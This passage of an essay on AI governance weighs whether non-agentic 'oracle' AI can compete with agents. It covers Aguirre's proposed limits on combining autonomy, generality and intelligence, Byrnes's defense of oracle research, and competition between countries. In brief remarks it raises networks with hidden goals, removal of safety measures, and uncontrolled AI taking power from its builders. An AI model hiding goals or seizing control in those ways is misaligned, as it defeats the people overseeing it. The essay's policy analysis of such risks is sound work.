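A good way to measure the value of agency would be to give one model the same problems with and without tools. Recent results in mathematics are less direct evidence, but they show what a system can do with few ways to act. Among the results from 2026, Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a solution can break down after a finite time when an outside force is included. They also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be. That proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Many of the manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch also have Lean proofs.

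None of this work required a system to send email, spend money or run a laboratory, which suggests that a system confined to a computer can compete at a very high level in mathematics. But the models may have searched for a long time, run code and learned from failed proofs, so the results don't show that a model can do this without choosing its own computations.

A pure reasoner is at more of a disadvantage in biology, because somebody has to test its ideas on real cells. But an agent also has to wait for the cells to grow, so where experiments take weeks, a reasoner that needs a person to start them may be only slightly slower.

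### Keeping three properties apart

Governments could also reduce the competition from agents by restricting which ones developers may build. In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre questions the idea that AGI is inevitable. He wants to prevent developers from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, a combination he says only humans now have.

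| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Aguirre's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding program | High | Low | Low | Allow |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low | Allow |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High | Allow |
| Very capable oracle | Low | High | High | Allow, but manage carefully |
| AGI, as he defines it | High | High | High | Don't build for now |

In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre also accepts systems made of several parts, none of them close to AGI, if people can follow how the parts work together. People would make the important decisions. Any part that acted by itself would need a guarantee that gives a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He hopes that mathematical proofs about programs will eventually provide such guarantees, though so far such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

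He accepts that waiting would delay cures for some diseases. He still favors it because people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, but may be unable to undo a disaster. This is a good reason to be cautious if the risk is large, but the cures will come too late for people who die of those diseases in the meantime.

Autonomy is also the easiest of the three properties to add. Anyone with a copy of a general and intelligent oracle can put it in a loop with a few lines of code. Limits on how companies build models would therefore not be enough. Governments would also have to control who can get the models and what software people connect to them. Aguirre does propose strict limits on the public release of powerful models, because users can remove the safety measures from a model they can modify. Even if the company keeps the model on its own computers, a customer's program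 can send it thousands of questions and act on the replies, so the company would have to watch for that too.

### Whether others will build agents anyway

People who doubt that non-agentic AI can keep us safe may think that a safe and capable non-agentic system is too hard to build, or that other people will build agents whether or not anyone builds such a system. These claims need different evidence. Even if LawZero produced a perfect pure reasoner, a trading firm would still make more money with a faster agent. Researchers also don't know how to check a network for hidden goals, and a worldwide ban on agents would not change that. Gwern's economic argument supports the claim about other people, while Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky is mostly about how hard the system is to build.

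Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), assumed that researchers could build a safe oracle and argued that competition from agents was no reason to give up on it. He made several points:

- People could ask the oracle how to build a better oracle, or a safe agent.
- Every safe design will have a more powerful and less safe rival, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere, and they could stop at oracles.
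- Turning an oracle into an unrestrained agent may take more technical work than removing the restraints from a safe agent.
- Inspectors could check a rule that AGIs may only display things on a screen more easily than a rule about how much impact an agent may have.

He also suggested, with some embarrassment, that oracles might only need to keep us safe until new ideas replace everything people now think about AI.

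In 2022 Byrnes added a note saying that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The note doesn't identify the errors, so each point has to be judged separately. The point about rival designs still seems right, and it applies to every safety measure that makes a system slower or weaker, including measures for agents. The point about technical work looks much weaker now that a short scaffold can turn a language model into an agent, though Byrnes had said the barrier might not be high.

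The rule about screens is clear but could fail in practice. A program could read the text on the screen and act on it, or a person could approve whatever appears there without thinking. One commenter also expected companies to insist that each upgrade was still narrow AI, especially if stopping would help a competitor.

Competition between countries makes agreement harder still. Genewein and colleagues describe a theory in which states that adopt powerful technologies tend to expand, while those that refuse lose influence. They also warn that strict rules in one country could move development to another, and think a worldwide agreement may be unrealistic.

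Aguirre replies that winning a race to AGI is worthwhile only if the winner can control it. He expects uncontrolled AI to take power from its builders instead of giving them more. A government that agrees with him has a reason to negotiate with its rivals, while one that expects to control its agents has a reason to hurry. Companies face a similar choice. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a leading developer will sometimes hold back its best models despite the competition, though it meant the pause to be temporary.
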